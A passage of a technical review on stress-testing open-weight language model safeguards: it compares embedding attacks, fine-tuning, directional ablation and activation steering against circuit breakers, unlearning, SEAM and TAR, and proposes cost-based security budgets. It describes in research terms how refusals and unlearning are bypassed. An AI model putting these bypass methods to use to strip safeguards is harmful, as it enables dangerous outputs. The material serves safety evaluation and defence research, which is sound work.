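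Counting a request as a success if any of its 20 outputs succeeds also gives the grader 20 chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flagged 2% of failed answers, and its errors were independent, it would report a success on 33% of requests where all 20 answers had failed. Schwinn and Geisler therefore read a sample of the outputs. They checked 20 for false positives and found one, but other outputs had answered the same request. Among 20 outputs that the grader had marked as failures, they found three successes. The samples are small, but they make it unlikely that grading errors explain the jump to 100%.

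The attack also reached 100% success on ordinary Llama-2, Vicuna and Mistral models, so it passes the check that the original attack failed. Schwinn and colleagues reported 100% success on the two circuit-breaker models in the published version of their own paper, but this is not an independent replication because Schwinn led both studies. Their universal attacks worked on 97.5% of unseen requests to the defended Mistral and 96.25% to the defended Llama-3, compared with 91.6% for ordinary Llama-2. This comparison is uneven because the search on the defended models was longer.

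#### What the defence is still worth

In their paper, Zou and colleagues call the embedding attack an "unrealistically strong" threat model for language models. Schwinn and Geisler agree for proprietary models, and consider the attack relevant mainly to open-weight ones. The attack is realistic for the models in this dispute because Zou and colleagues released the weights, so anyone can run it.

The re-test did not repeat the text attacks, so it doesn't overturn the large reductions in attack success reported for GCG and PAIR. Those reductions support using circuit breakers in a model behind an API. However, Schwinn and Geisler mention other evaluations, still in progress at the time, in which hand-written jailbreaks got past circuit breakers.

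Zou and colleagues also tested a separate classifier that reads the activations and stops the model when it detects harmful content. With this classifier, the embedding attack succeeded on about 12% of requests to Llama-3, close to the result for circuit breakers. The attack did not target the classifier, however, and someone who holds the weights could run the model without it. But circuit breakers are part of the weights, so an attacker has to work around them or train them away.

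### Using embedding attacks to predict other attacks

A developer might also run embedding attacks to estimate how a model would fare against text attacks that nobody has invented yet. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to make them forget hazardous biology. The versions came from several stages of training with each of eight unlearning methods.

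Che and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks, five that used text and six that altered the model's embeddings, activations or weights. The study capped the ℓ2 norm of the embedding and activation attacks, so it did not lift the limit. Every attack was universal, which made it harder to force the right answer to one particular question.

The main measure was accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology where guessing scores about 25%. The table shows the original model and five of the eight methods, each at the stage that best combined forgetting with general usefulness. The last column is a score for longer answers to ordinary questions, rescaled to range from 0 to 1.

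| Model | WMDP-Bio, no attack | After the best text attack | After the best tampering attack | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU (disturbs activations on hazardous text) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| ELM (imitates a model without the knowledge) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
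| TAR (trains against simulated fine-tuning) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Circuit breakers, here retrained to suppress biology rather than harmful answers in general, best combined forgetting biology with keeping the model useful. Text attacks recovered only 2 points of accuracy on this model, while the best tampering attack recovered 40. Adding LAT to RMU barely changed the gain from tampering, which was 32 points with LAT and 31 without. TAR resisted tampering far better than the other methods, but its model often had difficulty producing fluent text.

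Fine-tuning was the most effective form of tampering. A single update on 64 texts about non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues say in summary that fine-tuning undid unlearning within 16 steps, although their appendix lists some runs of 25 or 50. Their fine-tuning data came from biology, so it is unclear whether the attack taught the model anything new.

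#### How well the predictions worked

Capped embedding and activation attacks, pruning, and fine-tuning on unrelated text tended to succeed on the same models as text attacks. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success across all eleven attacks. This suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses and that a capped embedding test can help rank models by their vulnerability to prompts.

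Fine-tuning on biology was more useful as a cautious upper estimate of what text attacks could recover. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then used an unpublished text attack from the UK AI Security Institute that the defences' developers could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. The correlations were weaker than before, but pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text still correlated with the new attack's success.

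Predictions were also less reliable on a different biology evaluation from the Institute. Most tampering attacks had little predictive value there once the researchers controlled for each model's WMDP-Bio score.

The 65 models all descend from one model, and most are successive stages of the same few training runs. Che and colleagues note that the data points are therefore not independent. They repeated the analysis with jailbreaks on nine refusal-trained models and found no clear correlation between tampering and the main text attacks, but nine models are too few to show whether one exists.

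This is the best available argument that the developer's 5% test is informative. A poor score would be a reason to expect trouble from text attacks. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model instead, which usually recovered more than any prompt did in these experiments.

### Defences that assume the attacker will fine-tune

A threat model can be too narrow in the kinds of changes it allows as well as in their size. TAR, the method that resisted tampering best in the previous experiment, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and teaches the model to keep refusing after them. Another defence, SEAM, arranges the weights so that fine-tuning on harmful data damages the model's general abilities. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked whether an attacker needs to fine-tune models with these defences at all.

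They used prefilling and a version of directional ablation built into the weights of one layer. Neither attack needs gradients. The table shows success rates in per cent on three sets of harmful requests for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after ablation:

| Training | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| With SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
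| With TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM hardly protects the model against ablation. TAR protects it better, but the paper's conflicting numbers make it unclear by how much. In a second set of results for what should be the same attack, the attack success rate against TAR is 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench. The paper also reports a 29% success rate for TAR on HarmBench with no attack, although its abstract puts success rates without an attack below 10%. Prefilling alone was much weaker on these 8B models, adding at most 9 points.

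These rates again reflect many tries per request. Kuo and colleagues tested up to 96 edits, which differed in layer and strength, and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. An edit chosen at random succeeded on only 4% of BeaverTails requests to the SEAM model, compared with 2% without an attack. The edit that worked best on a separate set of requests succeeded on 58%, compared with 73% for all 96 together. A single edit chosen the same way succeeded on 84% of AdvBench requests but only 8% of HarmBench requests, where the five best edits together reached 90%. Most of the attack's strength therefore comes from finding a few good edits, which an attacker can then reuse.

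TAR's resistance also came with a large loss of capability. The model scored 47.4% on MMLU with TAR, compared with 68.0% for the original and 63.0% with SEAM. Someone who wants a capable model therefore has a reason to start from a different one.

#### Training against ablation

Kuo and colleagues propose a partial remedy called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). "Abliteration" is a common term for this kind of ablation. During training, ART finds the layer where ablation makes harmful answers most probable and applies the ablation to a copy of the weights. It then updates the original weights so that the ablated copy becomes less likely to give those answers, and also trains the unedited model to refuse.

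On Gemma-3-1B, ART reduced the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49% for the ordinary model, from 80% to 64% for the SEAM model and from 76% to 55% for the TAR model. The ordinary model also began refusing 11% of harmless requests, up from none, while the TAR model refused fewer than before. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART alone cut the success rate of ablation by 34 points but did not reduce that of fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR lowered the success rate of fine-tuning to 43% and that of ablation to 67%.

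ART is tested against the same kind of edit it trains on, as LAPT is with activation shifts. An attacker who removes several directions, or uses different data to find them, might do better. Kuo and colleagues present ART as a first step. They expect that robust safety for open-weight models will require removing the harmful knowledge, since a model that still has it can be made to use it.

### Gaps in the evidence

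Apart from the test on Llama-3-70B, these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Mistral families. None covered the largest recent open-weight models. Attacking a larger model takes more memory and computation, but none of the results suggests that size by itself protects a model. Llama-3-70B failed as completely as the small models, and Kuo and colleagues found that ablation worked better on the 8B Llama models than on the 1B versions.

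The studies also leave out how success depends on the relative size of the change. Let S(ρ) be the share of requests on which some change of relative size at most ρ works, which can only rise with ρ. The developer's test estimates S(0.05), and the unbounded attacks show that S reaches or approaches 100% on the models tested as ρ grows. Two models could pass the 5% test equally well even if one fails at 6% and the other only at 300%.

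Researchers could fill in part of this curve from attacks they have already run. The embedding attack by Schwinn and colleagues moves each entry of a vector by at most a fixed step η at a time. After T steps, a vector with d entries has moved no farther than

$$\|\delta_T\|_2\le \eta\,T\sqrt d$$

An attack with no norm limit may still make only a modest change if it succeeds after a few steps. Schwinn and colleagues report that individual attacks needed nine steps on average to get a compliant opening from the model. Appended vectors have no original to compare with, so researchers could measure the change by dividing the vectors' distance from their starting values by the average length of a token's embedding.

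This curve would be most useful to a host that enforces a cap, because it would show how much margin the cap leaves. It would also show whether adversarial training increases the perturbation size needed to break the model or only lowers the attack's success rate within the limit used in training.

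## What a successful unbounded attack does and does not show

An unbounded attack can succeed even when the model doesn't contain the information it outputs. With enough control over the embeddings or activations, an attacker can make a model print any text, including a recipe the attacker already had. This is injection, because the attack supplies the content. Elicitation draws out information already stored in the model, and only elicitation gives the attacker something new.

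The problem is clearest at the last layer, where an attacker who can replace the final activation at each step can give almost any token the highest score, and so in effect writes the answer. Whether an attack on a few input vectors can do the same depends on how much text those vectors can encode.

### How much text one vector can hold

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured this with random strings of tokens, which no model could know in advance. The attack changed the vectors of the first few tokens in a random context, with no limit on size, until the model continued with exactly the target string. (Despite the title, the detailed experiments all changed the vectors directly after the embedding layer, so they are embedding attacks.) The longest target that worked half the time followed

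$$t_{\max}=\kappa\,\frac{f\,a}{n}$$

where a is the number of vectors the attacker controls, f is the share of each vector's entries that the attacker may change, and n is the number of context-target pairs that one change has to serve. The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one fully controlled vector can fix. It was about 128 for Pythia-1.4B, or 119 in a fit to fewer experiments. Models in the Pythia family needed roughly 15 to 24 entries per output token. Distance hardly helped: in the smallest Pythia model, the attack was as strong with 100 unrelated tokens between the changed vector and the target as with none.

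In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one new vector in front of a text and trained it until the frozen model could correctly reproduce over 99% of the text's tokens. They used passages from novels and strings of random dictionary words. The table compares their results with Fort's for random tokens.

| Model | Entries per vector | Random tokens | Random words (in tokens) | Novels (in tokens) |
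|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 65 | 80 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 72 | 96 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 139 | 160 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | not tested | 316 | 512 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | not tested | 792 | 1,568 |

The two studies used different targets and success criteria, but their results agree closely for two of the three models that both tested. Llama-3.1-8B also reproduced 1,568 tokens of fan fiction published after its release, so memorised training text does not explain the result.

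Novels take up less room than random words because the model can guess part of them. Kuratov and colleagues therefore measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text:

$$C_H=H_{\text{without vector}}-H_{\text{with vector}}$$

H is the total cross-entropy of the text, which measures how poorly the model predicts it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reported reduction in H is about 4,900 bits for novels and 4,500 for random words. One vector therefore reduces H by a roughly constant amount, however long the text is. This makes injection harder to distinguish from elicitation, because a vector can supply the missing part of an answer that the model partly knows.

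The storage limit of the vector itself is higher. With b bits per entry, d entries and a vocabulary of V tokens, a vector can specify at most

$$L\le\frac{d\,b}{\log_2 V}$$

tokens, or about 3,860 for Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits. The 792 tokens of random words use about a fifth of that. Llama-3.2-1B stored more than twice as much random text as Pythia-1.4B in a vector of the same length, which the paper links to better pretraining. Newer models may therefore be easier to inject text into.

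A harmful answer of 500 tokens would fit comfortably in one input vector of Llama-3.1-8B, and with 16 vectors even the 1B model reproduced 7,168 tokens. So an attacker who optimises for a complete answer can make the model reproduce it word for word, and a grader would count this as a success.

### What a trained prefix cannot teach

Storing a text is much easier than teaching a model a skill. The evidence comes from prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors in front of the request at every layer and leaves the weights unchanged. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) construct a transformer that prints any chosen sequence of N tokens when it receives one vector with N entries, each encoding one token. In a second construction, the vector is a lookup table that assigns a response token to every possible request token.

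Both constructions rely on weights chosen for the purpose. With the weights of an existing model, the attention mechanism restricts what a prefix can do. In one attention head, position i gives position j a weight proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ), where the query qᵢ and the key kⱼ depend only on the vectors at those two positions. If a prefix vector s takes a share Aᵢₛ of the attention, the head's output becomes

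$$t_i=A_{is}\,W_V s+(1-A_{is})\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_V x_j$$

where xⱼ are the vectors of the request, Aᵢⱼ are their attention weights without the prefix, and W_V is one of the head's fixed matrices. The prefix adds something in the constant direction W_V s and shrinks everything else by the same factor. It cannot make the head attend more to one word of the request relative to another. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can draw out or combine skills from pretraining, but cannot teach a task that requires new attention patterns. Fine-tuning the same number of parameters can be enough to teach such a task.

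*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion. It treats a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training data and a prompt as evidence about which task applies. This implies that some tasks can't be achieved with any prompt and require changing the weights.

The attention result describes only one layer at a time. By the second layer, the request's own vectors already include the prefix's contribution, so their attention pattern can differ from the original model's. *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), by the same researchers, returns to the question, but the "can be" in its title leaves open whether this is true of a given chat model. The attention result also does not cover steering or ablation at the positions of the request,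 because these change the queries and keys directly.

This is consistent with the storage experiments, since Llama can evidently reproduce a text from a vector without new attention patterns. An attacker who already has a text can inject it, but is much less able to inject the ability to answer new questions. If an attacked model answers new questions correctly, the knowledge probably came from its weights.

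### Drawing the line between elicitation and injection

An attacker who optimises a vector until the model prints a complete recipe copied from a book learns nothing, because the attacker already had the recipe. If the attacker optimises only for a few opening words of agreement, and the model continues with correct steps that were not in the target, those steps came from the model. To classify an attack, one can compare the answer with everything the attacker used to build the vector, including any training examples, and count as elicited any facts that appear only in the answer.

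Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) report a harder case in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the requests alone, averaged the difference between the two models' activations, and added this difference to the original model as a steering vector. The original model gave no coherent harmful answers, while the steered model gave them to 23.3% of 313 requests from StrongREJECT and 35.3% of 300 from HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests.

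The vector seems to have made the original model answer the test requests with content it already had, rather than injecting that content. The vector does contain information from the fine-tuning, but the insecure code used for it contains no answers about subjects such as disinformation and illegal goods, which the requests covered. A vector built in the same way from secure code produced no harmful answers, and nearly all the responses were coherent, so the result depends on what the fine-tuning examples contained.

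The classification is less clear for requests about malware, because the coding examples could have contributed to the answers. Cao and colleagues scored the harmful StrongREJECT answers from 0 to 100 for programming content the request did not call for. The average was 11 for the steered model and 40 for the fine-tuned one, so some of the training material carried over. They also cite a 2026 study by Minder and colleagues, who found that adding such activation differences to a model makes it generate text related to the fine-tuning subject. The same vector can therefore elicit an answer about disinformation and partly inject one about code.

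### Controls against injection

The simplest precaution is to keep the answer out of the optimisation target. Optimising only for a compliant opening does not reward storing a recipe in the perturbation. Schwinn and colleagues' attacks meet this condition, as do steering vectors computed from requests without answers.

Researchers can also build one universal attack and test it on unseen requests. The requests must be new because a vector could store answers to the ones used to build it, as the lookup table constructed by Petrov and colleagues shows. The amount of each answer it could fix shrinks quickly as the number of requests grows. By Fort's formula, one vector in Pythia-1.4B serving 100 requests could fix only about 1.3 tokens of each answer, though this is an extrapolation, since Fort tested at most eight pairs at once. The unseen requests must also ask for different facts, since a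 stored recipe would answer a reworded version of the same question. Schwinn and colleagues' universal attacks worked on most unseen requests, which is good evidence that they did not depend on stored answers.

A third control is to give the attack few free parameters. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) notes that a longer prefix has more trainable parameters and more expressive power, and that training only the input vectors is less expressive than training a prefix at every layer. An attacker who takes a fixed direction and chooses only its strength sets a single number. At 16 bits, that number can take fewer values than one token from a vocabulary of 128,256. If the attacker also optimised the direction, its thousands of entries count as free parameters too.

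Grading should check whether the answer is correct, not only whether the model was willing to give it. A correct answer alone does not rule out injection, because an injected recipe can also be correct. Correct answers to unseen requests are strong evidence that the knowledge came from the model, since the attack would otherwise have to supply correct answers to questions that its author had not used.

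Another check is to run the attack on a model that lacks the knowledge. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes to extract linguistic information from GPT-2 and repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Accuracy on the random model was barely better than always guessing the most common category. It was still well above chance, so the prefix had learned something from its training data.

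To test whether an attack extracts dangerous knowledge from a model or supplies it, a model pretrained on filtered data would be a better comparison than one with random weights. An untrained network may be unable to decode text stored in a vector, so it could fail to produce the answer even when the attack supplied it. If a capable model without the knowledge gives the same answer under the same attack, the attack supplied the answer.

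### Why stronger steering can ruin an answer

An attack can satisfy every one of these controls and still produce nothing useful, because the change may damage the answer as well as the refusal. The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in which most tokens' probabilities rise and then fall, helps explain why. Its next-token scores are a fixed matrix times one context vector, and its steering vector is the average context vector for texts that express a concept minus the average for texts that do not. Adding this vector with strength α changes the probability of token z to

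$$p_\alpha(z)=\frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

M(z) is the token's average log-probability in the first group of texts minus its average in the second. Taking the derivative gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z)=M(z)-\mathbb{E}_\alpha[M]$$

where the last term is the average of M under the steered probabilities. A token gains probability while its own M is above this average. But stronger steering favours tokens with high M, so the average keeps rising and overtakes one token after another. Only the tokens with the very highest M never stop gaining.

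For example, take three tokens with starting probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and M values of −1, 1 and 3. The second token's probability rises to 32% at α = 1, then falls to 14% at α = 2 and 2% at α = 3, where the third token has 98%. Coherent text needs different words at different points, but strong steering leaves only a few words probable. In a real transformer, normalisation also eventually makes the output stop depending on the prompt, as described earlier.

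Weak steering costs very little. Near α = 0, the model's prediction error on ordinary text rises by

$$\Delta\text{CE}\approx\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}(M)}$$

where the last factor is the variance of M, averaged over contexts. Halving the strength therefore cuts the damage to a quarter. The theory also predicts that tokens unrelated to the concept reach their peak before related ones do. This suggests a middle range in which steering has a strong effect and the text is still varied. The position of the peaks depends on the prompt, so the best strength can differ from one request to the next.

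Cao and colleagues found such a range in Qwen3.5-27B. They added their insecure-code vectors at the first 16 of the model's 64 layers and tested five strengths on the StrongREJECT requests. A language model scored each answer's coherence from 0 to 100, and answers above 50 counted as coherent. At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent and one was harmful. The share that was both coherent and harmful rose to 8.63% at strength 2 and 37.38% at 2.5, then fell to 12.78% at 3 and zero at 5.

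The decline happened because the text became unreadable, not because the model had become safe again. The share of answers that were coherent, whether harmful or harmless, was 20.13% at strength 3 and 1.28% at strength 5, and the published examples of degenerate output consist of little more than formatting markers. Of the 63 answers that were still coherent at strength 3, 40 were harmful.

These figures come from one model, one set of vectors and five strengths, so they don't establish where the range lies in general. Coherence is also a weak test of usefulness, because a clear refusal and a fluent answer with the wrong facts both score well on it.

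### Accuracy lost under jailbreaks

To find out whether jailbroken answers are correct, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse questions whose answers researchers can easily check. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models to refuse questions on biology or mathematics, then tried to jailbreak them. In another version, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention crime or weapons, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training made it refuse most of them. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

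$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy after jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so failing to get past a refusal does not lower an attack's accuracy score.

Llama-3.1-70B answered 93.9% of the school mathematics problems correctly before the attack. PAIR reduced that accuracy by as much as 91%, which implies that the model answered only 8% or 9% of the problems correctly, although PAIR's rewriting model had instructions to leave the question itself unchanged. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related method called TAP got answers to more than 99% of the reworded problems, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

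The tax did not clearly depend on how often an attack succeeded. It was no smaller for larger models, and it did not consistently increase with problem difficulty. An attack success rate that measures only whether the model complies can therefore greatly overstate what an attacker gains.

However, an attack can remove refusals without losing much accuracy. Fine-tuning, the method that matters most for someone with the weights, largely preserved accuracy. So did many-shot attacks, although they got past the refusal on fewer than 20% of biology questions in one setting. Nikolić and colleagues tested no embedding or activation attacks, so how much accuracy those lose remains unknown. Directional ablation changed MMLU scores only slightly in Arditi and colleagues' tests, but MMLU does not measure accuracy on the requests that the model used to refuse.

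The same method would work well for unbounded embedding attacks. Researchers could train a model to refuse a harmless exam, attack it with targets that contain no answers, and compare its score with the original model's. Any drop in score would measure the tax, while a score well above the original would suggest that the attack had supplied information.

### A limit set by the usefulness of the answer

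An attacker who wants useful help from the model, not just embarrassing output, can use only changes that leave the answer correct and readable. The measurements on Qwen3.5-27B show that this limit does not correspond to a fixed ε.

The direction of the change matters as well as its length. Cao and colleagues reduced their steering vectors to between 1 and 15 dimensions and rescaled them to their original length, so a cap on the norm would not distinguish between the versions. The one-dimensional version produced no coherent harmful answers, while the ten-dimensional version produced them for 13.4% of requests.

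Location also matters, because a strength that ruins most answers at some layers can work much better at others. At strength 3, adding the full vectors at the first 16 layers produced coherent harmful answers to 12.8% of requests. Adding them at four later layers raised this to 23.3% in the main results and 33.6% in a second set of results for what appears to be the same configuration.

An attacker who gets garbled output can try a weaker change or a different direction. It is harder to tell whether a fluent answer is correct, particularly for someone who relies on the model because they lack expertise. They may follow a wrong answer without realising it, so the loss of accuracy caused by the attack can reduce the harm even when the attack appears to have worked.

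A developer could try to use this limit by training the model so that any change that removes its refusals also ruins its answers. SEAM attempts this for fine-tuning, but Kuo and colleagues bypassed it with ablation. To test such a defence, a developer would have to measure how accurate the attacked model's answers are after changes of many sizes and directions, including sizes far beyond 5%.

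## Budgets that describe an attacker with the weights

With unlimited money and data, anyone could train a dangerous model from nothing, so a risk assessment has to assume some limit on the attacker. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that a defence can at best make this onerous. To say how onerous, a developer needs a unit. For an attacker who holds the weights, a good unit meets four conditions:

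1. The attacker cannot go past the limit at will.
2. Two research teams who measure the same attack get the same number.
3. An attacker with a larger budget can do more harm.
4. The budget covers the cheapest way to get the harmful answer, not only the kind of attack under test.

### Eight candidates

The norm of a perturbation is easy to measure, and raising the cap on it never weakens the best possible attack. But only whoever hosts the model can enforce the cap, and it does not limit fine-tuning.

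The rank of an edit, meaning the number of directions it changes, has the same weaknesses. Directional ablation along one direction has rank one. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-one change takes 8,192 numbers and an unrestricted change takes about 16.8 million. Rank therefore shows how much the attacker had to specify, which is useful for detecting injection, but an attacker can choose any rank. A low-rank edit can also do more damage in practice than a high-rank one. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TAR, reports that the defence held up unevenly against fine-tuning methods that train only a few parameters.

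Optimisation steps are the most common unit in this field and are easy to count, but a step can process a few hundred tokens or a few hundred thousand, and its effect depends on the learning rate. An attacker can also run more steps.

Compute limits every attacker, but the cost of fine-tuning deters few. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs 8.6 hours for this, which costs about $26 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. Casper and colleagues similarly write that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. For a model with a trillion parameters, all of them active for every token, the same calculation gives about $3,750.

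Memory matters more for very large models. At 16 bits per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB and a trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000 GB. Fine-tuning every weight with a standard optimiser takes roughly eight times as much memory, while ablation takes little more than running the model. Memory is a threshold because an attacker gains nothing from having more once the model and the attack fit.

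The need for harmful training examples limits an attacker only where such examples are scarce. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 studies suggesting that they often are not scarce. Yi and colleagues prompted aligned models to write harmful examples, and Łucki and colleagues broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

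A limit on the attacker's data should matter more when the model never learned the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of a model's pretraining data, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the model on up to 300 million tokens of such text, roughly the length of 2,000 books. But the filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt contained a textbook or paper with the answer. An attacker who has the right document therefore doesn't need the training data, but has to find that document first.

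Skill is hard to measure. Tse and colleagues sort attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. They add that a professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. In that case, only the first person to make the edit needs the skill. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

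The last candidate for a budget is the capability the model retains after the edit. The other candidates are resources the attacker uses up, but the attacker wants to preserve capability, so no one has to enforce this budget. It also applies to every kind of attack.

| Candidate | Attacker cannot exceed it at will | Measurable | More means more harm | Covers the cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
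| Norm | No | Yes | For the best attack of each size | No |
| Number or rank of directions | No | Yes | For the best attack of each rank | No |
| Optimisation steps | No | Only with all settings fixed | Usually | No |
| Compute and money | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Yes, if the total includes every route |
| Memory | For large models | Yes | Only until the attack fits | No |
| Harmful examples | Where they are scarce | Yes, apart from their quality | Usually | No |
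| Skill | Until someone shares the result | Poorly | Yes | Partly |
| Capability kept | Yes | With suitable questions | Yes | Yes |

A budget in money comes closest to meeting all four conditions, provided it includes the cost of the attacker's working time. It doesn't measure whether the attack produced anything useful, so it also needs a requirement on how much capability the model keeps.

### The cheapest-route rule

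These two can be combined into one definition. Let F be a family of attacks, such as text jailbreaks, activation edits or fine-tuning. For an attack A, let c(A) be its total cost, and let U(A) be the share of tasks it answers correctly and usably, counting only tasks that the attacker did not use to build it. If the attacker needs a share of at least u, the security level of a model M is

$$C_u(M)=\min_{F}\ \min_{\substack{A\in F\\ U(A)\,\ge\, u}} c(A)$$

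The condition on U(A) excludes attacks that produce garbled text, and testing on unseen tasks excludes most of those that merely inject an answer.

Since C is a minimum, a defence against one family of attacks raises it only if that family set the minimum. Every published attack that succeeds gives an upper bound on C, but no list of failed attacks gives a lower bound, because the list may omit an attack that succeeds on a smaller budget. Averages over attacks can be misleading. If 25 attacks leave a model at 25% on a multiple-choice test, the score expected from guessing, and a 26th restores it to 70%, the average is 26.7%, but an attacker would use the 26th and get 70%.

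The cost per person also falls when people share attacks. If one person spends $10,000 on a modified model and 1,000 people download it, the average cost is $10 per download, but the people who download it pay only for storage and hardware.

In an invented example, a developer releases a model with a defence that withstands 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The attacker's time is worth $60 an hour, a rented processor costs $3 an hour, and the attacker needs correct answers to at least half of the unseen tasks.

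| Route (all figures invented) | Attacker's time | Processor time | Total cost | Correct answers on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning past 5,000 steps | 20 hours, mostly to collect data | 6 hours | $1,218 | 60% |
| Directional ablation with a public tool | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | $20.50 | 55% |
| Prefilling | 5 minutes | Negligible | $5 | 10% |

The security level is $20.50. Prefilling is cheaper but doesn't get the model to answer enough tasks. If the developer improves the defence to withstand 10,000 steps, fine-tuning becomes slightly more expensive, but the security level stays at $20.50. If the developer blocks ablation instead, the level rises to $1,218, unless there is a cheaper route that nobody has tried. An attacker satisfied with 10% can succeed for $5, so a developer who reports a security level also has to report u.

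Kuo and colleagues found the same kind of problem in SEAM, a defence against fine-tuning that gave hardly any protection against ablation.

### Budgets in published tests

TAR is the clearest example of a defence with a stated attacker budget. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the weights but limited compute, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. They also assume that the attacker will not use a significant fraction of the compute used to pretrain the model, because with that much the attacker could train a model without safeguards.

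The training procedure starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the program simulates fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps on the current weights θ and measures how well the attacked copies have recovered the harmful behaviour. It then updates the original weights to reduce

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

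where L_TR is low if the attack has failed, L_retain is low if the model still works normally, and the two λ set their relative weight.

The choice of L_TR shows why the number of attack steps matters. When the researchers rewarded the model for high prediction error on harmful text, it learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Such a defence would pass a ten-step test but fail a fifty-step one. Rewarding uncertainty, meaning predictions spread over many tokens, worked better and made the simulated attacks fail throughout.

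For the final test, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 attacks, most 500 steps long. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP before the attacks and the average after them. Guessing scores 25%. RMU has no special protection against fine-tuning.

| Subject | No defence | RMU | TAR | General knowledge, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
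| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

This is a large improvement over RMU, but general knowledge scores fell by an average of 10.6 points. The version of TAR for refusals was much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average success rate on harmful requests was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

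The figures after the attacks are averages, contrary to the cheapest-route rule. Tamirisa and colleagues also publish the result of each attack, and they report that the defence is weaker against methods that train few parameters and against some learning rates unlike those used in training. They included some of the attacks because these had broken earlier versions of the defence, which is good practice. All 26 attacks fine-tuned the model, and none edited its activations while it ran.

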